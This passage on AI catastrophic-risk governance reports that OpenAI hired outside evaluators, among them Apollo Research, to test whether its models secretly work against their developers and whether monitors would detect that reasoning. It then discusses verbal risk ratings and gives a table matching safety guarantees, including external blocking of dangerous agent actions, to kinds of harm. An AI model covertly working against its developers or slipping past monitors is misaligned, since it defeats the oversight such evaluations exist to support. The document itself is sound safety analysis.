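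A developer that writes and judges its own safety case has an interest in the outcome. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Favourable findings on all four would be useful evidence but would not yield a probability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi also notes that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

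### Risk ratings in words

Developers often describe the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. In 2025, Anthropic said there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that sabotage by its models would contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities uses the levels "High" and "Critical", which describe what a model could help to do, not how likely a disaster is.

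A phrase such as "very low" could mean 1 in 100 or one in a million. If a developer releases 20 models and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18% in the first case and 0.002% in the second. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids some of this confusion by giving its terms probability ranges, such as at most 10% for "very unlikely". That range would be far too wide for a catastrophe, so AI developers would need their own scale.

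Developers can reasonably defend describing risk in words, because a precise number without evidence can mislead more than a word does. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticised an early version of Anthropic's safety framework for setting specific numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. A developer could instead publish a range, the period and number of models it covers, and the evidence that would change it. If the evidence supports only a range as wide as 1 in a million to 1 in 50, the people who bear the risk have good reason to want to know that.

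### Matching the guarantee to the harm

The number of exposures in the table is the number of times the agent could cause the harm over its whole period of use, counting all copies.

| Kind of harm | Quality of the model | Number of exposures | Guarantee that fits | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo it, as with a failed copy | Outcomes known, probabilities rough | Any | Probability-one plan with a limit on retries and a fallback | Failures only take time, and the limit on retries gives a latest finishing time |
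| Irreversible but limited, such as one customer's data | Calibrated probabilities | Known | Chance constraint for the whole period, plus a penalty for each loss | The operator can compare options and check the figures against records, and the penalty discourages the agent from taking risks for trivial savings |
| Irreversible but limited | No model, but tests that resemble the real jobs | Few | Confidence bound, with the permitted risk divided among the jobs | Tests can support a limit of 1 in 1,000 but rarely one in a million |
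| Irreversible but limited | Complete outcome sets, unreliable probabilities | Any | Avoidance under every listed outcome, with a safe fallback | The guarantee needs no probabilities, and a good fallback makes it cheap |
| Catastrophic | The operator knows the dangerous actions and can block them | Unlimited | Avoidance under every outcome, enforced outside the agent | Any fixed risk would eventually become a certainty, and blocking avoids the need to estimate a tiny probability |
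| Catastrophic | Blocking is impossible, but good evidence limits the risk of each action | Few and counted | Lifetime risk budget, plus a rule that no single failure may cause the harm | The total stays below the limit, and the second rule gives some protection if an estimate is wrong |
| Catastrophic | No reliable model, only test results and a safety case | Many or unknown | None of the five promises; withhold the dangerous permissions or do not run the agent | Tests can't show a low enough rate, and a safety case can't replace the missing evidence |
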